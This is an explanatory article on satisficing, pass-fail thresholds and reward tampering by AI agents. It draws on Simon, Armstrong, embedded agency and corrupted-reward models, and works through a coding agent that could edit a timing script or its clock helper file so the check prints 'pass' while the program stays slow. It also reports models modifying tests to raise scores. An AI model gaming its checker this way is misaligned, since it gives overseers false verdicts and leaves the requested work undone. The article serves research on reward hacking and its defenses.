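# Why a pass-fail threshold stops limiting optimization once the agent can act on the checker

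## Background: thresholds, checkers and verdicts

A pass-fail threshold is the level that a result must reach to count as a pass. Driving tests have one, and so do most automated software tests. Developers of AI agents (systems in which a language model carries out a task by acting on a computer, instead of only writing a reply) use thresholds to grade the agents' work and to train later versions. AI safety researchers also saw thresholds as a way to keep agents from going to extremes, because an agent built only to pass gains nothing by exceeding the threshold. That reasoning assumes that the agent cannot change what counts as a pass, which may be false when the tests are in files that the agent can edit.

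### Maximizing and satisficing

The idea of "good enough" as a rule of choice comes from the economist Herbert Simon. Economists in the 1950s commonly described an "economic man" who knows the options, ranks every possible result, and maximizes by picking the option that leads to the best one. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) objected that there was no evidence that people can or do perform these computations when a choice is at all complicated. Simon replaced the ranking with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house, for example, might count any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory and take the first one. Simon called this satisficing in a 1956 paper.

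Simon expected the objection that the seller would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000. One answer was that offers on a house may come one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. But the larger benefit of using a threshold is that it saves thinking. Simon tried the method on two chess positions from the middle of a game, where a sequence of sixteen moves allows roughly 10^24 legal variations. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best one, Simon had to examine fewer than 100 lines.

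Simon's satisficer stops early because its knowledge and computing power are limited. AI safety writers borrowed the idea for nearly the opposite reason. They wanted machines to stop even when they could keep searching for better plans. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe the worry with a system that is told to make paperclips and uses every resource and trick it can find to make as many as physically possible. They write that people want such a system to "not try so hard" and to reach its goal pretty well, with plans that are clever but not maximally clever. Nick Bostrom had already suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that designers could have agents satisfice their expected reward instead of maximizing it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, also lists satisficing as a possible partial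 solution to the dangers of strong optimization.

Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) illustrates the appeal of a threshold with an imagined agent whose target is an expected nine paperclips. Once the agent is 90% sure it has built ten, the expected number is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it stops. It does not turn the rest of the universe into paperclips or repeatedly count the ten to make sure of them.

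Armstrong's post mostly warns that an agent able to rewrite itself might reach its target most easily by becoming a maximizer. Taylor and colleagues raise a simpler concern, that a clever system asked for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success may first consider a plan to make as many as physically possible. A satisficer can accept that plan because it clears the threshold. Satisficing is therefore safe only if the agent finds the easy plans before the extreme ones.

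These doubts are serious, and they depend on what one means by satisficing. But both concern what an agent might do to the world while pursuing its target. In both, the target is a number of actual paperclips, so the agent has to make some, whereas a coding agent's target is usually a test result.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that lets the model act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a text containing the user's request and a list of available tools. One of these tools runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, such as listing a folder or running a program. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output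 to the text, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of an agent asked to fix a bug in a login module. The agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to see which ones fail, edits the code and runs the tests again. It then fixes a style error, runs the tests once more and submits the change. The agent sees test results before anyone grades its work, and it uses them to decide what to do next.

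The agent's real product, as Bolin points out, is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine. Its final message might only say that the job is done. Tests are files too, so a command that can edit the program can also edit a test, if the agent has permission to write there. Codex describes those permissions to the model at the start, including which folders it may write to. Permission to write to a folder normally covers everything in it, so an agent that can edit the program can normally also edit any tests in the same folder.

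### From finished code to a verdict

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to building tests for agents, names the parts of the grading process. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the agent's work. It may be ordinary code, a second language model that follows written criteria, or a human. The guide separates the software that lets the model act from the software that sets the tasks, runs the graders, and records and adds up the results. Together they form the harness.

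Coding tasks mostly use graders made of ordinary code, because it is simple to check whether software runs and passes its tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of tasks, gives agents real problem reports from popular Python projects. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed.

When the agent stops, it leaves behind a folder of edited files. The harness then starts a test program, which runs the agent's code on some input, compares the output with the expected output, and reports success or failure, often as just a line of text or a number. The harness reads and stores that report. If a task has several graders, the harness combines their results, either by requiring all of them to pass or by comparing a weighted sum of their scores with a threshold. It may then average over repeated attempts and over many tasks, and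 people quote that average.

The verdict is the pass or fail that the harness stores for a task. The checker is everything that produces the verdict: the test files, the scoring script, the timer, any human or model grader, and the machine they run on. The definition is this wide because a fault in any of these parts can change the verdict. Anthropic describes an example task in which an agent must repair a login system that lets people in with an empty password. The graders include two test files, a model with a list of criteria for code quality, three code-analysis tools, and a check of the security log for a blocked login. Each grader reads a file or a record and uses the contents as evidence that the login system works.

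The outcome is the state of affairs that the task-giver wanted, regardless of the verdict. In this case it is a login system that keeps strangers out. Anthropic uses the word a little more narrowly, to mean the final state of the agent's environment. In its example, a booking agent may end by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A good checker looks at the database, not the announcement. Even so, the database entry is only evidence that the customer will get what they wanted, a seat on the plane.

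A checker can fail work that achieved the intended outcome or pass work that didn't. The guide describes how the model Claude Opus 4.5 failed an airline booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. Simpler mistakes also cause failures. Some tasks in another collection, Terminal-Bench, required a script but didn't specify where to save it, even though the tests checked a particular location. Such errors waste good work, but an engineer who investigates a surprising failure has a fair chance of finding them. Incorrect passes are harder to notice because few people investigate a success.

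Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the law to AI and argues that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize, because nobody can tell in advance when more optimization will start to do harm.

Much of the pressure on these measures comes from training. In reinforcement learning, as Gabriel describes it, an agent learns by trying to maximize a numerical reward. For a coding agent, the reward can be the verdict itself, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The model attempts a task many times, the harness scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, training reinforces a pass without working code just as it reinforces an honest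 pass, meaning one the agent reached by bringing about the outcome. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes passing tests as a proxy for working code, meaning a stand-in for what people care about, and says that training can reinforce cheating when cheating raises the score.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well by means that nobody intended. In a 2025 explanation of how models cheat on tests, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judges whether a test measures what it should by asking whether the model's solution went against the evaluator's intent. This criterion applies whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing something unwelcome.

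### The timing script

Suppose a company has a program that takes 10 seconds to produce a daily sales report, and someone asks a coding agent to make it run in under 2 seconds. The program's folder, which the agent is allowed to write to, also holds a short timing script. The script runs the program and measures how long it takes, then prints "pass" if the time is less than 2 seconds and "fail" otherwise. When the agent finishes, the harness runs this same script and stores the word it prints.

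In an honest pass, the agent might read the program and find that it loads the same price list from disk for every order, several thousand times in all. It changes the code to load the list once. The script now measures 1.7 seconds and prints "pass", and the agent submits.

Here the threshold works as its supporters hoped. The program runs in 1.7 seconds, which is under the 2-second threshold, so the agent has no reason to make it faster. If the instruction had been to make the program as fast as possible, the agent would have had reason to continue. It might have rewritten everything in a faster language, or shut down other people's jobs on the same machine to free the processor.

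The agent can also get the script to print "pass" by editing it. It can replace the subtraction with the number 1, or delete the comparison so that the script always prints "pass". Either edit takes one line. The report still takes 10 seconds, but the harness records a success. Both edits are examples of tampering, which means getting a pass by changing the checker, or what the checker receives, so that it no longer measures the outcome. NIST cites January 2025 observations by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that models tried to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, often with success.

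Simon's house seller can accept or refuse an offer but cannot change what a buyer is prepared to pay. Simon's theory treats the relationships that determine each option's payoff as fixed conditions of the choice, which are "not themselves the objects of rational calculation". An agent that can write to the timing script, however, can change the relationship between its actions and its payoff by editing a few lines of text.

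Simon also considered what happens when a chooser finds no satisfactory option. It may lower its standard, like a seller who drops the price after a month without offers, or it may look at options it had not considered before. The task-giver has fixed the coding agent's standard at 2 seconds, so if the agent runs out of improvements to try and the report still takes 4 seconds, it can admit failure or widen its search. The script is in the same folder as the program, so a wider search could include editing it. If the agent can edit the script, what does "under 2 seconds" limit?

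## What a pass-fail threshold limits, and what it assumes

A threshold sorts an agent's plans into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Thousands may be acceptable, but the agent can carry out only one. What a 2-second threshold limits therefore depends partly on how the agent chooses among the plans that meet it. Writers on satisficing have had several methods in mind.

### Ways to choose an acceptable plan

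Simon's house seller takes the first acceptable offer. An agent that works like this considers plans one at a time and carries out the first one it expects to reach the threshold. The threshold limits how long the agent searches, but it does much less to limit what the agent does. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* pointed out that the choice depends on the order in which the plans come up.

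How much searching this saves depends on how high the threshold is. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) considers agents that choose repeatedly among options with unknown chances of a reward. An animal that has to find food about every other day could set its threshold at a success rate of 0.5 and accept any feeding ground that good. But if the best ground has a success rate of 0.8 and the second best 0.6, only the best meets a threshold of 0.7, and satisficing becomes the same as optimizing. If the threshold is 0.9, no ground meets it. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a satisficing algorithm in that position keeps exploring and never settles on an option, unless it can adjust its threshold based on what it observes.

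An agent could instead look for the acceptable plan that uses the least of some resource, such as time or computing power. If u is the result that matters, E[u] its expected value, t the threshold and c the amount of the resource a plan uses, this agent minimizes c among the plans for which E[u] ≥ t. This is probably what most people mean by doing just enough. It limits only c, and it brings back a kind of maximizing, since the agent now looks for the largest possible saving. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia article about AI systems that don't try too hard, raises a similar concern that a system meant to keep its side effects small may behave strangely if it pushes them as close to zero as possible.

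A satisficer might also pick at random. The one in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives every acceptable option the same chance.

Finally, an agent might maximize P(u ≥ t), the probability of passing. It would then gain from making success more certain, though not from exceeding the threshold. Arbital's example is a system whose task is to paint a car pink. It scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success beats one with a 0.999 chance. If using a little more energy always makes success a little more likely, the system has a reason to use all the energy it can reach. Telling it to accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success would allow a modest plan but, as with Taylor and colleagues' paperclips, wouldn't rule out the extreme ones.

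### Expected results and actual results

Some of these differences come down to where the cap goes in a formula. Armstrong's satisficer, with its target of an expected nine paperclips, in effect values a plan at min(E[u], 9). A commenter suggested that E[min(u, 9)] is closer to what people have in mind. Here the agent first ignores every paperclip beyond the ninth in each possible result, and only then takes the average. The two formulas agree about a plan that is certain to make nine paperclips, but they can disagree wildly about gambles:

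| Plan | E[u] | min(E[u], 9) | E[min(u, 9)] | P(u ≥ 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| A 90% chance of ten, otherwise none | 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| A 10% chance of ninety, otherwise none | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A 10^-100 chance of 10^101, otherwise none | 10 | 9 | 9 × 10^-100 | 10^-100 |

The last gamble, which is the commenter's, will almost certainly produce no paperclips, but Armstrong's satisficer can accept it because the expected number is ten. An agent that uses E[min(u, 9)], which caps each result at nine, would reject the gamble and just make nine paperclips. But that agent values the 90% plan at only 8.1, so it also has a reason to improve on that plan, and may make spares or keep recounting to be more certain that it has nine.

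*Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) separates the same two ideas for agents that learn by trial and error. An agent can look for options whose average reward is above a threshold, or for options whose reward on a given occasion is likely to be above it. The difference matters for the timing script, which times a single run. A rewritten program that takes half a second on half its runs and 3 seconds on the rest averages 1.75 seconds, which is under the 2-second limit, but the script would fail it half the time.

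### Aiming at a target

All of these satisficers accept more than the threshold requires. Jobst Heitzig and others have developed what they call aspiration-based designs, which can also set an upper limit. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024), which Heitzig co-wrote, describes an agent that must bring the expected totals of several quantities into an acceptable range. It gives the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. An expected total of eleven pieces would miss this target, and so would nine. An ordinary satisficer is the special case in which the range has no upper end.

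The agent uses its model of the environment to work out which expected totals it could still reach after each possible action. It then selects a few candidate actions and chooses among them at random, with probabilities that keep the expected total within the range. When it sees what happened, it sets a new target for the remaining steps and repeats the process. Dima and colleagues prove that this method meets the original target, as long as the target was achievable and overlaps the range of totals the method works with. Because many plans usually meet the target, the researchers want to use separate safety criteria to favor cautious actions when choosing among them.

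The guarantee applies to expected totals, so on its own it would permit a coin toss between no fruit and twenty pieces. It also assumes that the agent's actions can't change how the fruit is counted. In the paper's math, a fixed function assigns an amount to every step the agent might take. The formulas for the paperclip agents make the same assumption, since u is always the actual number of paperclips.

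### Do satisficers become maximizers?

Armstrong's argument from 2011 starts by comparing two agents that both pursue some quantity U. At every decision, the maximizer takes the option with the highest expected U, while the satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. We should therefore expect at least as much U from a world with the maximizer in it:

E[U, given that a maximizer of U exists] ≥ E[U, given that a satisficer of U exists]

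Armstrong considers a satisficer that can rewrite its own code and has found a complicated strategy for reaching its target. Setting aside cases in which others punish an agent for being a maximizer, the satisficer could also reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer, which might be much simpler than carrying out the strategy. Armstrong concludes that, unless very careful programming rules this out, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

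The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is an acceptable plan, not that the satisficer will choose it. But a commenter called BruceyB came up with a case in which no other plan is acceptable. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine meets her target. Before the toss, she therefore expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. A maximizer would hold out for the ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally can reach her target only by rewriting herself.

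One commenter replied that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could commit to a whole strategy before the toss, including refusing the nine. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer of that kind would behave like a maximizer anyway. Another commenter thought this claim was too strong, because the agent could still choose in its original way whenever several strategies met the target.

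Others objected to the definition, arguing that if the cap is part of what Sally values, as in E[min(u, 9)], a tenth paperclip is worth nothing to her, so she gains nothing by becoming a paperclip maximizer. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer of a quantity with an upper limit, and that the rest of the disagreement was about words. His answer seems right. His original argument applies to agents that check whether an expected value is high enough, and it doesn't automatically carry over to everything people call a satisficer.

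In 2015 Armstrong argued instead that the real problem with satisficers is that their behavior is undefined. Suppose an agent can meet its target by pressing a button within the next minute to make a single paperclip. It could just press the button. It could also turn itself into a maximizer of something unrelated that still has a reason to press the button, or send out another machine to convert the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. All of these plans meet the target. The agent's instructions don't define the minimum necessary action that we imagine it will take, so designers have to add that part deliberately.

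In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong tried to specify what a satisficer needs beyond a threshold to be properly limited. Roughly, its existence should make little difference to agents with other goals. It also shouldn't effectively help a maximizer of its own goal, or effectively resist an agent with the opposite goal. These conditions are demanding, and a threshold doesn't ensure any of them.

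### Why a perfect checker doesn't solve these problems

Even with a perfect paperclip counter that no agent could alter or deceive, Armstrong's satisficer could accept the 10^-100 gamble, Sally would have a reason to rewrite herself, and the agent with the button could make cream cheese first. These problems arise because there are many ways to reach a real target, and some are reckless or do enormous damage.

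By contrast, an agent that edits the timing script can leave almost everything else as it was, including the slow program, so a remedy for excessive effort may do nothing about tampering. Arbital's article describes the goal as a system that paints one car pink, has little effect on anything else, and stops. If the checker is a database of car colors, changing one entry also takes little effort and has little effect on anything else, but the car stays its original color.

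### The plans that pass and the plans that work

Let O be the set of plans that achieve the outcome, and V the set that get a pass verdict. In the timing example, O contains every plan that leaves the company with a program that produces a correct sales report in under 2 seconds. V contains every plan after which the script prints "pass". The plans in both sets include honest passes, such as loading the price list only once.

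Some plans may be in O but not in V. For example, a program that normally takes 1.9 seconds might fail because another job slowed the machine during the test. Other plans are in V but not in O. These include the one-line edits to the script and some plans that leave it alone. A program that instantly prints yesterday's report would pass, because the script measures only time.

The task-giver wants a plan from O, and the agent chooses one from V. If every plan in V is also in O, the agent will achieve the outcome whether it takes the first passing plan, the easiest or a random one, though it may still do harm on the way. The threshold also has to leave enough of O inside V. Otherwise, an agent that could do the job honestly will fail and keep searching.

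In practice the two sets never match perfectly, but a threshold can still be useful if the plans the agent is likely to find and choose are in both. Counting plans is a poor way to judge this. If V contains a million honest passes and one edit to the script, the sets are almost identical by count, yet an agent that always takes the passing plan that requires the least effort may choose the edit every time.

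A stricter threshold can make passing a less reliable sign that the program is faster. Suppose that with a 2-second threshold the agent would find twenty passing plans, of which eighteen speed up the program and two make the script print "pass" no matter what. At 1 second, perhaps only three of the speedups still pass, and at a tenth of a second none do. The other two plans pass at every threshold, so the share of passing plans that speed up the program drops from 90% to 60% and then to zero.

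This happens because the edits change the rule for what belongs to V. With a fixed checker C, a plan passes if C(x) = pass, where x is the work the plan leaves behind, so a well-made C constrains the work. When plans can alter the checker, a plan passes if C′(x′) = pass, where C′ is the checker as the plan leaves it and x′ is whatever that checker receives. The agent can then leave the work as it is and choose a C′ that accepts it.

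All the kinds of satisficer have this problem. An agent that takes the first acceptable plan may fix the program or edit the script, depending on which it opens first. An agent that takes the plan requiring the least effort will compare the effort of a one-line edit with that of finding out why the program is slow. An agent that maximizes its chance of passing has an additional reason to tamper, because the fixed program takes 1.7 seconds and might go over 2 on a busy machine, whereas a script that always prints "pass" never fails. An aspiration-based agent must get the measured time to between 1.5 and 2 seconds, but having both limits doesn't help if it can make the script report 1.7.

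### The argument in four premises

These observations lead to an argument with four premises:

1. The agent accepts whatever yields a pass verdict. It need not have any particular liking for tampering, as long as it doesn't rule tampering out. An agent that cares whether the report is really fast, or that refuses to edit a test under any circumstances, doesn't fit this premise.
2. The agent's actions can alter the checker. In other words, the checker is within reach, as the timing script is.
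3. Some alteration costs less than an honest pass. The cost has to include everything the agent takes into account, such as the work of finding the alteration and any risk of getting caught. If the script were well protected and the program had one obvious flaw, the honest fix could be cheaper.
4. The agent's way of choosing favors cheap or easily found plans. Taking the cheapest acceptable plan does this by definition, and taking the first one found does it whenever cheap plans tend to come up early. Choosing at random among all the passing plans need not.

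When all four premises are true, the agent will tend to pass by altering the checker. It may still sometimes speed up the sales report honestly, for instance if it notices the repeated loading of the price list before it looks at the script. But the 2-second limit now constrains only what the script prints, so the agent can pass even if the report takes as long as it did before.

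## When the checker is part of the agent's environment

Premise 2 is that the agent's actions can alter the checker. This is true when the checker is a script in a folder the agent can write to, but much of rational choice theory does not account for it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) attribute this gap to standard models that treat an agent as separate from the world it acts on.

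### Agents outside and inside their world

Their example of a separate agent is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into images. He looks for the presses that lead to the most reward. Nothing in the game can change his brain, and he never has to think about himself.

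Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. The best-known formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing in the environment can overwrite its procedure for choosing actions.

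Emmy, by contrast, is inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, and she is too small to hold a complete model of her surroundings. She can think about and alter herself. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything else. This last feature matters most for premise 2, because if the device that scores Emmy is also made of ordinary parts, actions that change ordinary parts can change the device.

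The timing script and the sales program are both text files, and nothing built into the computer distinguishes the program the agent is supposed to work on from the script that checks its work. The company can tell the agent not to change the script, or set file permissions that prevent it, but someone has to add that rule and make sure it is enforced.

A coding agent is in some ways more like Alexei than Emmy. The language model receives and returns text, much as Alexei has a screen and a controller, and editing the timing script doesn't change the model itself. But the agent can edit the script that scores it, and that is enough for premise 2. Agents that improve themselves are more like Emmy. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) deals with agents that modify their own harness and pass the changes on to later versions, so tampering can persist and build up over many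 rounds.

Whether Premise 2 holds depends on the set-up. According to *REALab* (2020), which describes a platform for studying tampering, the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes secure access to feedback. That assumption may be unrealistic when an agent can corrupt a human supervisor or the program that computes its reward, but it is reasonable in other cases. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately gives a model write access to its tests so that it can rewrite the test function and replace the real checks with print statements that always pass. The paper warns against treating this as typical of production systems, since restricting an agent's permissions on the tests is usually simple.

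### The reward button

Demski and Garrabrant discuss wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, as part of a wider problem they call robust delegation. This is the problem of handing a goal to a more capable agent and being sure that the agent will pursue it. Suppose AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever AIXI does something they like, hoping it will work out what they want. AIXI would get even more reward by taking control of the button than by pleasing the programmers.

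The programmers could move the button inside the agent, as a sealed box that issues rewards and punishes any attempt to modify it. Demski and Garrabrant think an agent that understood the situation would still have an incentive to take over the box if its aim was to get high output from it. (They see more promise in agents that judge plans differently.) Their general lesson is that "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked". AIXI is a dualistic agent, so the button example also confirms that the problem can arise even when the agent isn't embedded, as long as its actions can reach the button.

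They connect this to Goodhart's law, which they divide into four mechanisms:

- In the regressional form, the measure is only loosely correlated with the goal. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will usually find the team less talented than its height suggested.
- In the extremal form, optimization pushes the measure into an unusual range where the correlation no longer holds.
- In the causal form, raising the measure doesn't raise the goal, because the measure was never what produced it. Carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain.
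- In the adversarial form, other agents manipulate the measure on purpose.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that wireheading could be extremal, causal, or perhaps its own category. For a pass-fail check, the causal reading seems better. A "pass" from an edited script is no more extreme than a "pass" from an unedited one, but the edit breaks the connection between the result and the program's speed.

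A threshold is a sensible defense against the extremal form because it lets the agent stop before it reaches the strange region. It does much less about a broken causal connection. Carrying a moderate number of umbrellas, for example, doesn't cause any rain. Demski and Garrabrant also expect the causal form to appear at lower levels of optimization than the extremal one, so an agent might run into it without trying very hard.

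### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what agents modeled on AIXI would do if they could control their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and supplies a small program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first, the program passes everything through unchanged.

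An agent that maximizes reward will program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It has to believe that the box exists, but it doesn't have to be certain. If r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box, it will use the box by the time it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r̄) to the box's existence. For r̄ = 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is the closest match to a pass-fail threshold. Its utility is 1 when it achieves its goal and 0 otherwise, and it can achieve the goal only once, so it gains nothing by doing better. But the agent judges success by its observations. It also prefers to finish sooner, because each extra step halves the value of success.

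Suppose the box needs m steps to display observations that satisfy the goal, while actually achieving the goal takes n. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will use the box once the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 2^(m − n). If faking success takes two steps and achieving it takes ten, this threshold is 2^(−8), or 1 in 256. If both take equally long, the threshold is 1, and the argument gives the agent no reason to prefer the box. The agent's choice in this model therefore depends on which route is shorter, and all-or-nothing utility doesn't prevent it from faking success.

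Of the two other agents in the comparison, one tries to predict its observations correctly, and it also uses the box to give itself a sequence that is easy to predict. The other seeks knowledge about its environment, and it avoids constant use of the box because it learns nothing from a display it has programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that only this last agent is really interested in the outside world. They argue for these results and give proofs only where they can.

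Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code as well, so the agent can in effect die. The reward-maximizing agent must now keep running to keep receiving its fake reward. In a simplified case, they show that it behaves optimally by acting exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. An agent that needs a single pass has less reason to guard anything afterward, because the harness has already stored the verdict.

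### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, developed a more general model. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues split the reward in two. The true reward r measures how good a state really is, and the observed reward r̂ is what the agent receives. Both lie between 0 and 1. A corruption function K, which can differ from state to state, connects them:

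r̂ = K_s(r)

In an ordinary state s, K_s leaves the reward as it is. In their example of a corrupt state, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum. In the shower, K_s turns every true reward into 1.

The model covers more than tampering, because K describes how far the observed reward departs from the true one, whatever the cause. Everitt and colleagues also apply the model to a boat-racing game in which an agent kept circling a lagoon to hit the same targets, scoring highly while losing every race. The agent did not tamper with the scoring system.

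Can an agent learn to avoid corrupt states from its observed rewards? Everitt and colleagues prove a "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that it can't do so without some further assumption. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.7 when it bakes cakes. These readings fit at least two possible worlds:

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward in the first world | True reward in the second world |
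|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In the first world, water has broken the sensor and the robot should bake. In the second, the shower reading is correct and the cake reading is wrong. The robot receives the same readings in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it always showers, it loses 0.7 per step in the first world compared with what it could have earned, and if it always bakes, it loses the same amount in the second. If it splits its time equally, it loses 0.35 per step in either world, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss.

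The proof of the theorem applies this trick to every possible world, replacing each true reward r with 1 − r and adjusting the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent then misses in the altered world whatever it gains in the original. So if every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, any agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst agent imaginable.

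Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a model that allows every kind of corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. They see it as a reason to state one's assumptions, but some natural assumptions are too weak. Suppose only two states are corrupt, high true rewards are common, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. Suppose also that the agent knows about corruption and treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which this agent still loses 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The agent settles on the state that looks best given the rewards it has observed, but in one of the worlds consistent with those observations, that state is the worst.

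Other assumptions do help. Everitt and colleagues get better results when the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that true reward changes gradually between neighboring states, so corrupt states show up as spikes in the observed reward. In two small grid worlds, an ordinary learning agent went straight to a corrupt corner and earned an average true reward of 48. An agent that detected the spikes earned 64, the best possible, though it needed about twice as much data as one that saw the true rewards.

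This method looks poorly suited to pass-fail rewards, because the true reward itself jumps between neighboring states. A program that takes 2.01 seconds gets 0 and one that takes 1.99 seconds gets 1, so success normally appears as a sudden change from fail to pass.

The No Free Lunch theorem also has limited relevance to today's coding agents, which don't learn what people want from reward alone. The agent with the timing script can read the request for a faster report and may understand that editing the script won't produce one. The theorem is more relevant to developers who look only at stored verdicts, and to training that rewards only those verdicts.

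### Two places to tamper

The corruption function describes the result of tampering but not where in the checker it happens. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the implemented reward function, usually a computer program that turns information about the world into a number, from tampering with the information that program receives.

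An agent tampers with the reward function if its influence breaks the conditions under which the designers expected that function to match their intentions. Designers typically expect the agent not to interfere with the function's source code or any human feedback that trains it. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update that always gives it the maximum reward.

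An agent tampers with its input if it changes how observations relate to the relevant facts beyond the range the designers intended. Turning its head is a normal way for a robot to change what its camera records, but taping a picture over the lens is tampering. Similarly, a self-driving car could exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, then stop driving.

The paper represents these possibilities with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows lead from the agent's actions to its reward through everything that affects the reward. In the timing example, three paths lead from an edit to the verdict:

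| What the agent does | Causal path |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest fix | edit → sales program → measured time → verdict |
| Tampers with the reward function | edit → timing script → verdict |
| Tampers with the input | edit → clock → measured time → verdict |

The second path is open because the agent can delete the comparison in the script. For the third, suppose the script gets the time from a helper file in the same folder. If the agent edits that file so that the clock runs at a tenth of its normal speed, a 10-second run measures as 1 second, and the unchanged script still prints "pass". Protecting only the script would therefore leave the third path open.

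As Everitt and colleagues explain, a path in such a diagram shows only that the agent may have an incentive to use it, while the absence of a path rules that incentive out. Whether an agent gains by tampering depends on details such as whether its reward is already as high as it can go.

They illustrate both forms in a small grid world where the intended task is to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the agent can change the reward for rocks and diamonds by walking over certain tiles. The best strategy for a standard reward maximizer is to set both rewards to +1 and collect everything. In another version, stepping on a tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a picture stuck to its camera lens. The strategy that earns the most reward is to fill all four visible squares with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area.

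In the mathematics of the grid world, the special tiles are like any other tiles. Everitt and colleagues note that one can't identify tampering with the reward function in a standard Markov decision process, because what counts as tampering depends on which part of the environment people interpret as the reward function and which conditions they expect to hold. This is a formal counterpart to the point that someone has to say which of the two text files is the checker.

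The timing example also fits the 2017 model. A state s is the condition of the folder and the machine when the agent finishes. The true reward r is 1 if the program produces a correct report in under 2 seconds, and 0 otherwise. The observed reward r̂ is 1 if the script prints "pass". If the agent fixes the program itself, both rewards are normally 1. If it instead deletes the comparison or slows the clock enough, the program is still slow but the script prints "pass", so r = 0 and r̂ = 1.

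### What changes when the agent needs only t

A reward maximizer looks for the state s with the highest observed reward K_s(r), where r is the true reward. An agent with a threshold t accepts any state where K_s(r) ≥ t, while the task-giver wants a state where r ≥ t. The threshold changes which observed rewards the agent accepts, but it doesn't change K_s, the relationship between observed and true reward. In the shower, K_s(r) is 1 whatever r is, so the shower meets every threshold up to the maximum.

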